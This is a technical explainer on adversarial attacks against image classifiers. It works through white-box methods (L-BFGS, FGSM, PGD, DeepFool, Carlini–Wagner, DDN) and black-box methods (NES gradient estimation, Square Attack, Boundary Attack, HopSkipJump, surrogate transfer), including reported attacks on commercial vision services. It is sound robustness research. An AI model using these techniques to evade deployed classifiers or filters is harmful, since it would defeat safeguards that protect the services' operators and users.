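Szegedy and colleagues were studying how deep networks represent images, and had no spammer or malware writer in mind. Their problem was the one from the first section, finding the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen class t, with L2 as the norm. The condition on the output is hard to handle directly, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another. So they replaced it with a penalty:

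minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ being a valid image.

Here the loss is measured against the target class, so lowering it makes the target more probable. They solved this with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel within its range. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. They repeated the calculation with different values of *c* to find the smallest perturbation that worked. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it is only approximate.

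In the four-pixel classifier, a larger *c* penalizes changes to the picture more heavily. For the cat picture and the target "dog", the best perturbation at c = 30 has an L2 norm of about 0.07, and the label is still "cat". At c = 10, the norm is about 0.13 and the label is "dog". The label switches at about c = 20, where the norm is 0.10, the exact distance to the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the minimum *c*, but with their printed formula, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest *c* that still produces the target class.

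The best-known pictures in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" were made to fool AlexNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomly chose photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered each one so that the network labelled it "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this is the root-mean-square change per colour value, the measure defined for the paper's digit experiments, it amounts to about 1.7 levels out of 255. The researchers report finding such images for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, including one with about a billion parameters.

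On MNIST, the direction of a perturbation evidently mattered far more than its size. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of both a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly 16 times as large, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the altered digits on models that had not been used to compute them. The table gives some of the error rates, with the effect of random noise on the same model for comparison. "100-100" and "200-200" stand for networks with two hidden layers of those sizes.

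| Examples computed for | Shown to | Average distortion | Error rate | Error rate with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, stronger weight decay | Linear classifier, weaker weight decay | 0.1 | 87.1% | 5.0% (noise 0.1) |
| 200-200 network | 100-100 network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 0% (noise 0.1) |
| 100-100 network | 200-200 network | 0.058 | 6.6% | 0% (noise 0.1) |
| 100-100 network | Same design, trained on different images | 0.062 | 5.9% | 2.4% (noise 0.06) |
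| The same examples, enlarged | Same design, trained on different images | 0.1 | 43% | 2.7% (noise 0.1) |

Perturbations made for one network could fool another, but most of the minimal ones failed when the two networks were trained on different images. One likely reason is that a minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary of the model it was made for, and another model's boundary may be in a slightly different place. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 raised the error from 5.9% to 43%, while random noise of that size had almost no effect. Later studies found much stronger transfer.

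### Why this was surprising

People who worked on spam already knew that an attacker could defeat a classifier, but the words added to a spam message were visible to the recipient. The changes that made the network classify photographs as ostriches were too small for anyone to see.

The result also conflicted with the common assumption that a network will give a picture almost identical to a training example the same label. Szegedy and colleagues point out that researchers took this for granted when they expected deep networks to do something harder, such as recognising an object from a new viewpoint, where the pixels are very different from those in any training picture. Many older methods build in this property explicitly, and imperceptible changes to a photograph don't normally change what it shows. But networks that misclassified fewer than 2% of ordinary test digits could get every digit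 wrong after a small, well-chosen change.

Depth alone can't explain this, because the simplest linear classifier in the same experiments failed at nearly the same distortion, 0.062. A linear classifier with extremely strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small, failed only at 0.14, but it got 20% of the unaltered test digits wrong.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limit was a factor of 2.75 for the first layer, and multiplying the limits for all eight layers gives roughly 790,000. A small total would have proved that tiny perturbations are harmless. This one is large enough to allow the failures they had found, but it doesn't prove that tiny perturbations are harmful, because the network may never magnify an actual perturbation by that much.

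Continually mixing newly altered digits into the training data brought a small network's test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. This worked only when training also included perturbed outputs from the hidden layers. The error rates are for unaltered digits, so they don't show whether the network became harder to attack.

To explain the phenomenon, Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every ordinary input, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to any real number. Random test images would then almost never include one, but an optimiser could find one near any starting image. They acknowledged that they didn't know how often such inputs occur.

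## How does an attacker who can see inside the model find the smallest change?

For a linear classifier, an attacker can calculate the smallest perturbation exactly. Suppose the classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The input (1, 0.5) has a score of 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier answers "cat". The attacker has to lower the score by 1 to reach the decision boundary.

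By the L2 norm, the shortest route runs directly against the weights w = (3, −4). Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by ‖w‖₂ = √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The perturbation is

δ = −(score / ‖w‖₂²) · w = −(1/25) · (3, −4) = (−0.12, 0.16).

The smallest change moves the input to (0.88, 0.66), where 3 × 0.88 and 4 × 0.66 both equal 2.64, so the score is 0. The length of this change is √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.2.

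The L-infinity norm measures only the largest single change, so the attacker can change both values by the same amount s without increasing the norm. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by s reduces the score by 3s + 4s = 7s, which gives s = 1/7, or about 0.143. The new input is (6/7, 9/14), where both terms of the score are 18/7 and cancel. Each solution is the smallest only under its own norm. The L2 solution changes one value by 0.16, which is more than 0.143, and the L-infinity solution has an L2 length of about 0.202, which is more than the L2 solution's 0.2. In both cases the attacker has to go slightly further to cross the boundary.

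No smaller change can work, because a perturbation of L2 length r lowers this score by at most 5r, and one that changes each input by at most r lowers it by at most 7r. In general, the distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights (for L2) or by the sum of their absolute values (for L-infinity). With several classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each wrong class, using the gap between the two logits and the difference between the two sets of weights, and picks the smallest result. In the four-pixel classifier, the cat logit is 4 above the dog logit and their weights differ by 20 on each of the four pixels, so the L-infinity distance is 4/80 = 0.05.

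Over a short enough distance, a deep network is approximately linear in its input, with the input gradient as the weights. The main attacks differ in how much they rely on this approximation.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the L-infinity solution directly to deep networks. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

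x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ loss is the input gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The 0.06 shift that changed the classifier's answer for the four-pixel image from cat to dog was a step of this kind.

The attack needs only one gradient calculation, and for a linear model with two classes it is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%. On all ten digits, a deeper network had an error rate of 89.4% at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget would be far too large for a photograph, but they defend it because each pixel of these digits means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered images.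 They attribute the method's success to networks behaving almost linearly.

FGSM is fast but imprecise. It changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, even if much less would do, and its direction is reliable only near the starting point. Suppose a classifier of one-pixel images answers "dog" for values between 0.55 and 0.65 and "cat" for everything else, and its gradient at 0.5 points upwards. A step of 0.3 from 0.5 lands on 0.8, beyond the "dog" region, so the attack fails, although a change of just over 0.05 would have worked. Something like this may happen in real networks. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found that on some datasets FGSM could not cause every image to be misclassified, even with a very large ε.

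### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio replaced the single step with several smaller ones of size α, and recalculated the gradient each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵢ, y))).

The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range from 0 to 1. In the one-pixel example, a step of 0.1 moves the pixel to 0.6, and the attack succeeds.

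Most researchers now call this attack projected gradient descent (PGD). Carlini and Wagner credit the refinement of FGSM to Kurakin's group, while *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) credits it to Mądry and colleagues, who made it the standard test of robustness. Biggio and colleagues had already attacked PDF classifiers in 2013 by taking fixed steps and returning to the permitted region. "Projection" means moving a point to the nearest permitted one. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker clips each coordinate of the perturbation to between −ε and ε, and under an L2 limit, scales an overlong perturbation back to length ε. Many versions also start from a random point within the budget so that repeated runs follow different paths.

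In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran both attacks on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.4% of the unaltered test images.

| L-infinity budget | Error rate under FGSM | Error rate under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 24.9% |
| 0.15 | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.20 | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

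These results may understate what PGD can do. Each step moved a pixel by 0.01, so 20 steps could move it by at most 0.2. At a budget of 0.15, a pixel that started at the wrong end of its permitted range could be up to 0.3 from the other end, too far to reach.

PGD works within a fixed budget, so to find the smallest change, the attacker runs it repeatedly with different budgets, for example by halving the interval between a budget that works and one that doesn't.

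### DeepFool: the linear solution, repeated

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the nearest boundary point directly. For a classifier with two classes and a score f, DeepFool treats the score as linear around the current point xᵢ and takes the exact L2 step for that linear version:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

The algorithm repeats this step from the new point until the label changes. Because the steps often end on the boundary itself, it finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each wrong class at every step and moves towards the closest.

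For a curved example, let the score be x₁x₂ − 0.25 and the input again be (1, 0.5), so the score starts at 0.25. The gradient is (0.5, 1), and the first step, (−0.1, −0.2), lowers the score to 0.02. The second step leads to about (0.893, 0.280), where the score is roughly 0.0001. The total perturbation has a length of 0.245 before the extra 2%. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.933, 0.268), 0.242 away from the input. DeepFool comes within about 1% of the minimum, but it stops when it reaches the boundary instead of searching along it for a closer point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

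On GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.08. The 25-fold difference in perturbation size overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the comparison used L2, which FGSM doesn't try to minimise, and used one FGSM budget for all the images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The comparison with L-BFGS, the method of Szegedy and colleagues, is fairer. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two attacks found perturbations of 2.3% and 2.4%, but L-BFGS took over 50 seconds per image and DeepFool took 1.1.

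### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, which adds a penalty for missing the target class to the size of the perturbation, but they changed the penalty. Their L2 attack on a target class t minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the best other class beats the target, and it is zero once the target wins.

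In the four-pixel example with "dog" as the target, f starts at 4. Shifting every pixel by s in the direction that lowers f adds 4s² to the squared length and reduces f to 4 − 80s. The sum 4s² + c(4 − 80s) is smallest at s = 10c, so with c = 0.003 the search stops at 0.03, short of the boundary at 0.05. With any c of 0.005 or more, it stops at 0.05, because f can't go below zero and moving further only adds length. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the algorithm mainly shortens the perturbation once the input has the target label. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the label has changed.

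An attacker who wants the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer sets κ above zero. With κ = 2, the dog logit must be the highest by 2, the shift per pixel grows to 0.075, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 88%.

Using logits also avoids a numerical problem. Multiplying all the logits of the four-pixel classifier by 100 would leave the boundary where it was, but the probability of "dog" for the original picture would be around 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A computer working with 32-bit numbers stores that as zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero too, so FGSM wouldn't change any pixels. The difference between the logits would still have a usable gradient.

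Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalty functions on handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets. With their preferred way of keeping pixels valid, attacks using the logit difference always succeeded, while those using the same difference between probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but their average perturbation was 4.35 instead of 3.47. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the lack of a single value of the penalty constant c that suits the whole search. When the network is confident, the cross-entropy gradient is tiny near the original image and about a million times larger near the adversarial one.

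To keep pixels valid, they optimise over a new variable wᵢ for each pixel and set

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker can use any optimisation method without clipping.

The attacker also has to choose c. If c is too small, the attack never reaches the target class. A large c does no harm in the four-pixel example, but in a real network it makes the first steps move quickly towards the target class, with little weight on distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of penalty functions, they tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps each, although 1,000 steps were usually almost as good. The smallest c that worked gave a result within 5% of the best c in 70% of cases. Finally, they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels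 of a real image file and, if rounding makes the attack fail, repair it by changing single pixels.

The L-infinity norm needs a different penalty, because its gradient affects only the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. A descent step shrinks the first change and may let the second grow past it. The next step then shrinks the second and may let the first grow. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% each time the attack succeeds with all changes below it.

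### Changing only a few pixels

Gradient descent can't minimise the L0 norm directly, because a pixel counts as changed whether it moves by 0.01 or 0.9. Carlini and Wagner instead eliminate pixels one at a time. They first run their L2 attack with every pixel available. They then multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f with respect to that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed, and permanently restore the least useful pixel to its original value. They repeat this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. In the four-pixel example, the cat becomes a dog with shifts of 0.05 on four pixels, then 0.067 on three, 0.1 on two and 0.2 on one.

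An earlier method by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), starts with no pixels in the set and adds two at a time. At each step it picks the pair that most raises the target's logit while lowering the other logits. For a random target on handwritten digits, JSMA changed 45 or 56 pixels on average, depending on the version, while elimination changed 16. JSMA was impractical for ImageNet because each step would have to consider about 2³⁶ pairs.

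On Inception v3, elimination changed an average of 410 pixels, about 0.5% of the picture, when the target class was chosen at random, and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class. Few pixels change, but the change to each is not small, and on handwritten digits the changes were visible.

### Aiming for a particular class

To make FGSM or PGD targeted, the attacker computes the loss for the target class t and moves in the direction that lowers it:

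x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t)).

The Carlini–Wagner attack lets the attacker choose the wrong answer. DeepFool is untargeted, and directing it to the boundary with a chosen class can fail because a third class may score higher there. In the four-pixel classifier, the nearest point where "cat" and "bird" tie is (0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5), an L2 distance of 0.28 from the original picture. Both logits there are −2, but the dog logit is 2, so the classifier answers "dog". The bird logit has to at least match both of the others, and the nearest point where it does is (0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4), 0.32 away.

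Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of target class affects the size of the change needed. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, they targeted the easiest of the nine wrong classes, a random one and the hardest. Every attack succeeded. The table gives the average distances.

| Norm | Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST digits | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
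| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L2 | MNIST digits | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L-infinity | MNIST digits | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The hardest class took roughly two to four times as much change as the easiest. The CIFAR-10 figures for the easiest class are somewhat too low because the network already misclassified a fifth of the images, which therefore needed no change.

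Requiring a specific wrong label lowers the success rate of weak attacks far more than that of strong ones. With a random target, FGSM succeeded on 42% of the digits, 51% of the CIFAR-10 images and 2% of the ImageNet photographs, and for the hardest class it succeeded on 1% or less. The iterated version succeeded at least 98% of the time in every case. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10, it found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack (0.0078 against 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer examples for every norm and dataset. They also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level out of 255, is enough to give a photograph any desired label. Their own ImageNet averages are slightly higher, at 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for a random class and 0.01 (about 2.6 levels) for the least likely one.

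### Adjusting the size during the attack

Searching for c takes a lot of computation because each value requires a fresh optimisation. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) removed that search in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Their attack, DDN, uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the perturbation. If the network already misclassifies the current image, DDN makes the next perturbation slightly shorter. Otherwise, it makes the next one slightly longer.

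In the linear example, with changes of 5%, this rule quickly gets close to the true distance of 0.2. A search that starts at 0.25 in the right direction succeeds at 0.238, 0.226, 0.214 and 0.204, fails at 0.193, and succeeds again at 0.203. It continues this way, and the distances at which it succeeds slowly shrink. In a deep network, the search improves the direction at the same time. Rony and colleagues report that as few as 100 steps can produce L2 perturbations comparable to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

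The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L-infinity. After a success, it shrinks the permitted radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it expands it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds the same rule into PGD and sets the starting radius with the linear formula, dividing the distance in score by the norm of the gradient.

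### Why the result is only an upper bound

Every distance these attacks find is an upper bound on the true minimum. To prove that no smaller change works, the attacker would have to rule out every closer point. For the linear classifier, a one-line inequality is enough to prove this. The corresponding calculation for a deep network usually gives a bound that is far too loose, as the layer-by-layer limit for AlexNet was.

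Gradient-based attacks examine only some of the possible changes. FGSM examines one, while the others follow a path downhill that may end at a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore suggest starting from several random points near the original. More starting points can lead to a smaller change, but they can't prove that it is the smallest.

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so further searching can only make the model look weaker. Scionis and colleagues use this to save effort when comparing defences. If a low-compute attack shows a new model to be less robust at every budget than an established model appears under a high-compute attack, they reject the new model without further testing. This is a reasonable screening rule, but it doesn't justify their conclusion that the new model is less robust, because a better attack might also lower the established model's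 figure.

### Which attacks come closest, and at what cost?

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, some undefended and some trained to be robust. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. For each image, the benchmark recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found. An attack that matched this minimum on every image would score 100%. The table gives selected results for CIFAR-10. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and σ-zero is a gradient-based attack designed for L0.

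| Norm | Attack | Score | Passes | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 1,998 | 292 |
| L0 | FMN | 85.3% | 2,000 | 279 |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 1,996 | 278 |
| L2 | APGD | 92.9% | 1,530 | 709 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 40.6% | 511 | 21 |
| L-infinity | APGD | 97.5% | 1,530 | 712 |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 62.9% | 60 | 8 |
| L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner | 62.5% | 1,961 | 2,314 |
| L-infinity | DeepFool | 46.8% | 257 | 64 |

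On ImageNet, σ-zero again led for L0 and DDN for L2. A targeted version of APGD led for L-infinity with 99.2%. It attacks several wrong classes in turn and keeps the smallest perturbation, so aiming at particular classes can help even an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

The low score of the Carlini–Wagner attack partly reflects the limit of 2,000 passes. Most implementations normally take 10,000 steps in each of several runs, so Cinà and colleagues had to reduce this. Some also compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which doubles the number of backward passes. DeepFool stopped long before the limit because it cannot improve a perturbation once the label has changed.

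Nearly all the leading attacks separate step size from gradient size, so a very small gradient doesn't stall them, and the winning attacks all take smaller steps as they go. The implementation mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. For L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version but about 26% in a widely used library, which restarted the attack five times by default and used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. For L2 on ImageNet, the original version scored 36.2% with a cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 95.9% with a loss based on differences between logits.

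No single attack found the smallest perturbation for every image, so Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination of attacks under a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. They chose the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. For L0, most of the passes went to σ-zero, and for L1, most went to their own minimum-norm version of APGD. For L-infinity, most went to that same version of APGD and, at the highest limit, to restarts of PDPGD, an attack that adjusts the balance between perturbation size and misclassification as it runs. For L2, the largest share went to PDGD, which is closely related to PDPGD. DDN was available but received no passes, presumably because the other attacks together already found most of the small perturbations it would have contributed.

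Combinations of this kind compete with AutoAttack, the usual suite for testing defences. Across all budgets, the L2 combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models. It used 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 on those models at its standard budget alone. AutoAttack doesn't report distances, so Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve from ten budgets per model. For L-infinity at the standard budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, and the combination equalled or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models, even with 12,000 passes.

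Raising the limit from 4,000 to 12,000 passes improved the average L2 score from 98.8% to 99.6% and the L-infinity score from 99.3% to 99.6%. These scores are relative to the best result from the same pool of attacks, so a score near 100% doesn't rule out much smaller perturbations that none of the attacks can find.

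## How does an attacker succeed without seeing inside the model?

The attacks in the previous section all use the input gradient, which an attacker can't compute without the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can use the model's outputs instead. If the model returns a score for each class, the attacker can make small changes to the picture and see which way the scores move. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still find the decision boundary and follow it. An attacker who can't send any test pictures has to compute the adversarial example on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that the same picture also fools the target.

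### Estimating the gradient from scores

The four-pixel classifier gives the cat picture a 98.2% probability of being a cat. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises this to 98.49%, and darkening it by 0.01 lowers it to 97.78%. The attacker converts these two probabilities into losses, about 0.0152 and 0.0225, and divides the difference by 0.02, the gap between the two pixel values. The result is about −0.36, which matches the true gradient for that pixel. Estimating the whole gradient takes eight queries, two for each pixel.

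A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so estimating the gradient once, with two queries per value, takes 301,056 queries. PGD would need a new estimate at every step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut this cost by changing all the pixels at once in random directions. Their method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a technique for optimising a function without its derivatives. For a targeted attack, the estimated gradient is

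(1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where P is the probability of the target class, u₁ to uₙ are *n* random directions and σ is a small step, 0.001 in their experiments. The more a direction raises the target's probability, the more it counts in the sum, and a direction that lowers the probability counts negatively. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with this estimate.

An estimate made with 50 queries uses only 25 random directions, while the input to Inception v3 has 268,203 dimensions. The estimate is therefore almost at right angles to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle between them is at most about 0.01). But the errors vary randomly between steps and tend to cancel, while the small correct part adds up. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, and succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 photographs.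 The median was 11,550 queries, enough for 231 steps.

### Random search with squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It makes a random change to the input, queries the model once, and keeps the change only if the true class's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring other class.

Suppose an attacker targeting the four-pixel classifier has a budget of 0.06 and starts by brightening all four pixels by that amount. The cat logit still leads the dog logit by 4. Darkening the second pixel instead increases the lead to 6.4, so the attacker rejects that change. Darkening the first pixel cuts the lead to 1.6, and darkening the third as well brings it to −0.8, so the classifier answers "dog". The attack took four queries, half as many as a single pixel-by-pixel gradient estimate.

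The attack starts by dividing the photograph into vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifting each stripe by the full budget, up or down at random in each colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts everything inside it by the full budget, with one random sign per colour channel. For a 224 × 224 picture, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and later ones are smaller. Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer of these networks computes weighted sums over small square patches, and a solid square completely covers more of these patches than the same number of pixels in any other arrangement. In a test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet photograph classifier, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, compared with 401 with scattered pixels that had independent signs.

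With a budget of 0.05, Square Attack made ResNet-50 misclassify every photograph it had originally classified correctly, with a median of 11 queries. On another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the photographs. This budget is nearly 13 levels out of 255, and the changes are visible. With a budget of 4 levels, where the changes are imperceptible, the median for ResNet-50 rose to 213 queries and the attack failed on 0.3% of the photographs.

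An attacker needs far more queries to get a particular wrong answer than to get any wrong answer. On Inception v3, with a budget of 0.05, the median rose from 24 queries for any wrong answer to 2,859 for a random target class, although every targeted attack succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues also had to change the loss, because the difference between the target's logit and the highest other logit, which works well in the Carlini–Wagner attack, used too many queries here. They suspect that with 1,000 classes, the class with the highest other logit keeps changing, so a step against one class undoes a step against another. Cross-entropy, which takes all the classes into account, worked better.

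Random search can even beat attacks that have full access to the model, because it doesn't rely on gradients, which can be misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier on which PGD, a gradient-based attack, was known to work poorly. With an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly classified, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses random search, left 2.4%.

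### When the model shows only its top results

Many services return scores for only a few of the most likely classes. An attacker who wants a skiing photograph to be classified as "dog" then has no score to work with, because "dog" isn't in the list. Ilyas and colleagues start instead from a photograph of a dog. They repeatedly move it closer to the skiing photograph, as far as they can while keeping "dog" in the list, and then use NES to raise the score for "dog" again.

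One such attack targeted Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with several thousand labels and scores that are neither probabilities nor logits. The attack started with a photo of skiers and could change each colour value by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255. The altered picture still looked like the skiers, but the service's top label was "dog" at 91%, with "snow" also listed at 84%. This was a single picture, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds against the service.

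### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the service returns only one label, most small changes to the picture leave that label the same. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) start from a picture that already has a wrong label and bring it closer to the original. The starting picture can be random noise for an untargeted attack and is a photograph of the target class for a targeted one.

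At each step of the Boundary Attack, the attacker first moves the picture in a random direction that keeps it at the same distance from the original, and checks that the label is still wrong. If it is, the attacker moves the picture slightly towards the original and checks again. Near a flat stretch of the boundary between labels, about half of these random moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary there, and the attacker shortens them. The attack ends when it can't move the picture any closer to the original.

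The Boundary Attack's results are nearly as good as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and about a third shorter than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack with default settings. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per photograph to finish, while the Carlini–Wagner attack made 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

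An attacker who only wants a convincing picture can stop much earlier. In one targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues started with a picture of a Dalmatian and gradually made it more like a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the network still classified the picture as a Dalmatian. They also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities, using only the top label each returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

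The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed trial. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use failed and successful trials alike to estimate the gradient. Each round has three steps:

1. Search the line between the current picture and the original, halving the interval each time, until the picture is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Send many slightly altered copies of this picture. Add up the directions that keep the wrong label and subtract those that don't.
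3. Move in the resulting direction, which leads away from the boundary, and halve the step if the label is no longer wrong.

The next round starts from this new picture and searches back towards the original, usually reaching the boundary at a closer point. In the four-pixel classifier, the uniform grey picture (0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55) lies on the boundary between "cat" and "dog". Slightly darkening the first or third pixel, or brightening the second or fourth, gives "dog". The opposite changes give "cat". The attacker can therefore find the same direction as the true gradient from eight labels. Further inside either region, all eight trials would return the same label and the attacker would learn nothing from them, so the first step has to find the boundary.

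The first round uses 100 queries for the second step, and later rounds use more. Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks against a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original photograph.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | Boundary Attack, random target class | HopSkipJump, random target class |
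|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

Spread evenly over the picture, a distance of 0.84 changes each colour value by about half a level out of 255, and a distance of 10.95 changes it by about 7 levels. An attacker who sees only labels therefore needs far more queries for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one to keep the change equally small. The starting point may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues start from an arbitrary photograph of the target class and note that the search may get stuck in a poor local minimum.

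*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions without finding exactly where each one crosses the boundary. The attacker moves the same distance in both directions, and if only one of the resulting pictures fools the model, the direction that produced it is better.

### Attacking a surrogate instead

An attacker can run any white-box attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and then send the resulting input to the target. Biggio and colleagues did this with PDF classifiers in 2013. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues found that some digit images altered to fool one network also fooled others.

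An attacker can build a surrogate by copying the target's behaviour. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) generate artificial inputs, use the target to label them, and train the surrogate on those labels. They use the surrogate's derivatives to choose the next inputs. After 800 queries, examples computed on the surrogate fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Papernot's team had itself trained the hosted models, on small datasets such as handwritten digits, and that the attack was untargeted. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had yet shown the method to work on more varied pictures such as ImageNet photographs.

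The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) report that a neural network or logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) can serve as the surrogate for every type of model they studied except decision trees.

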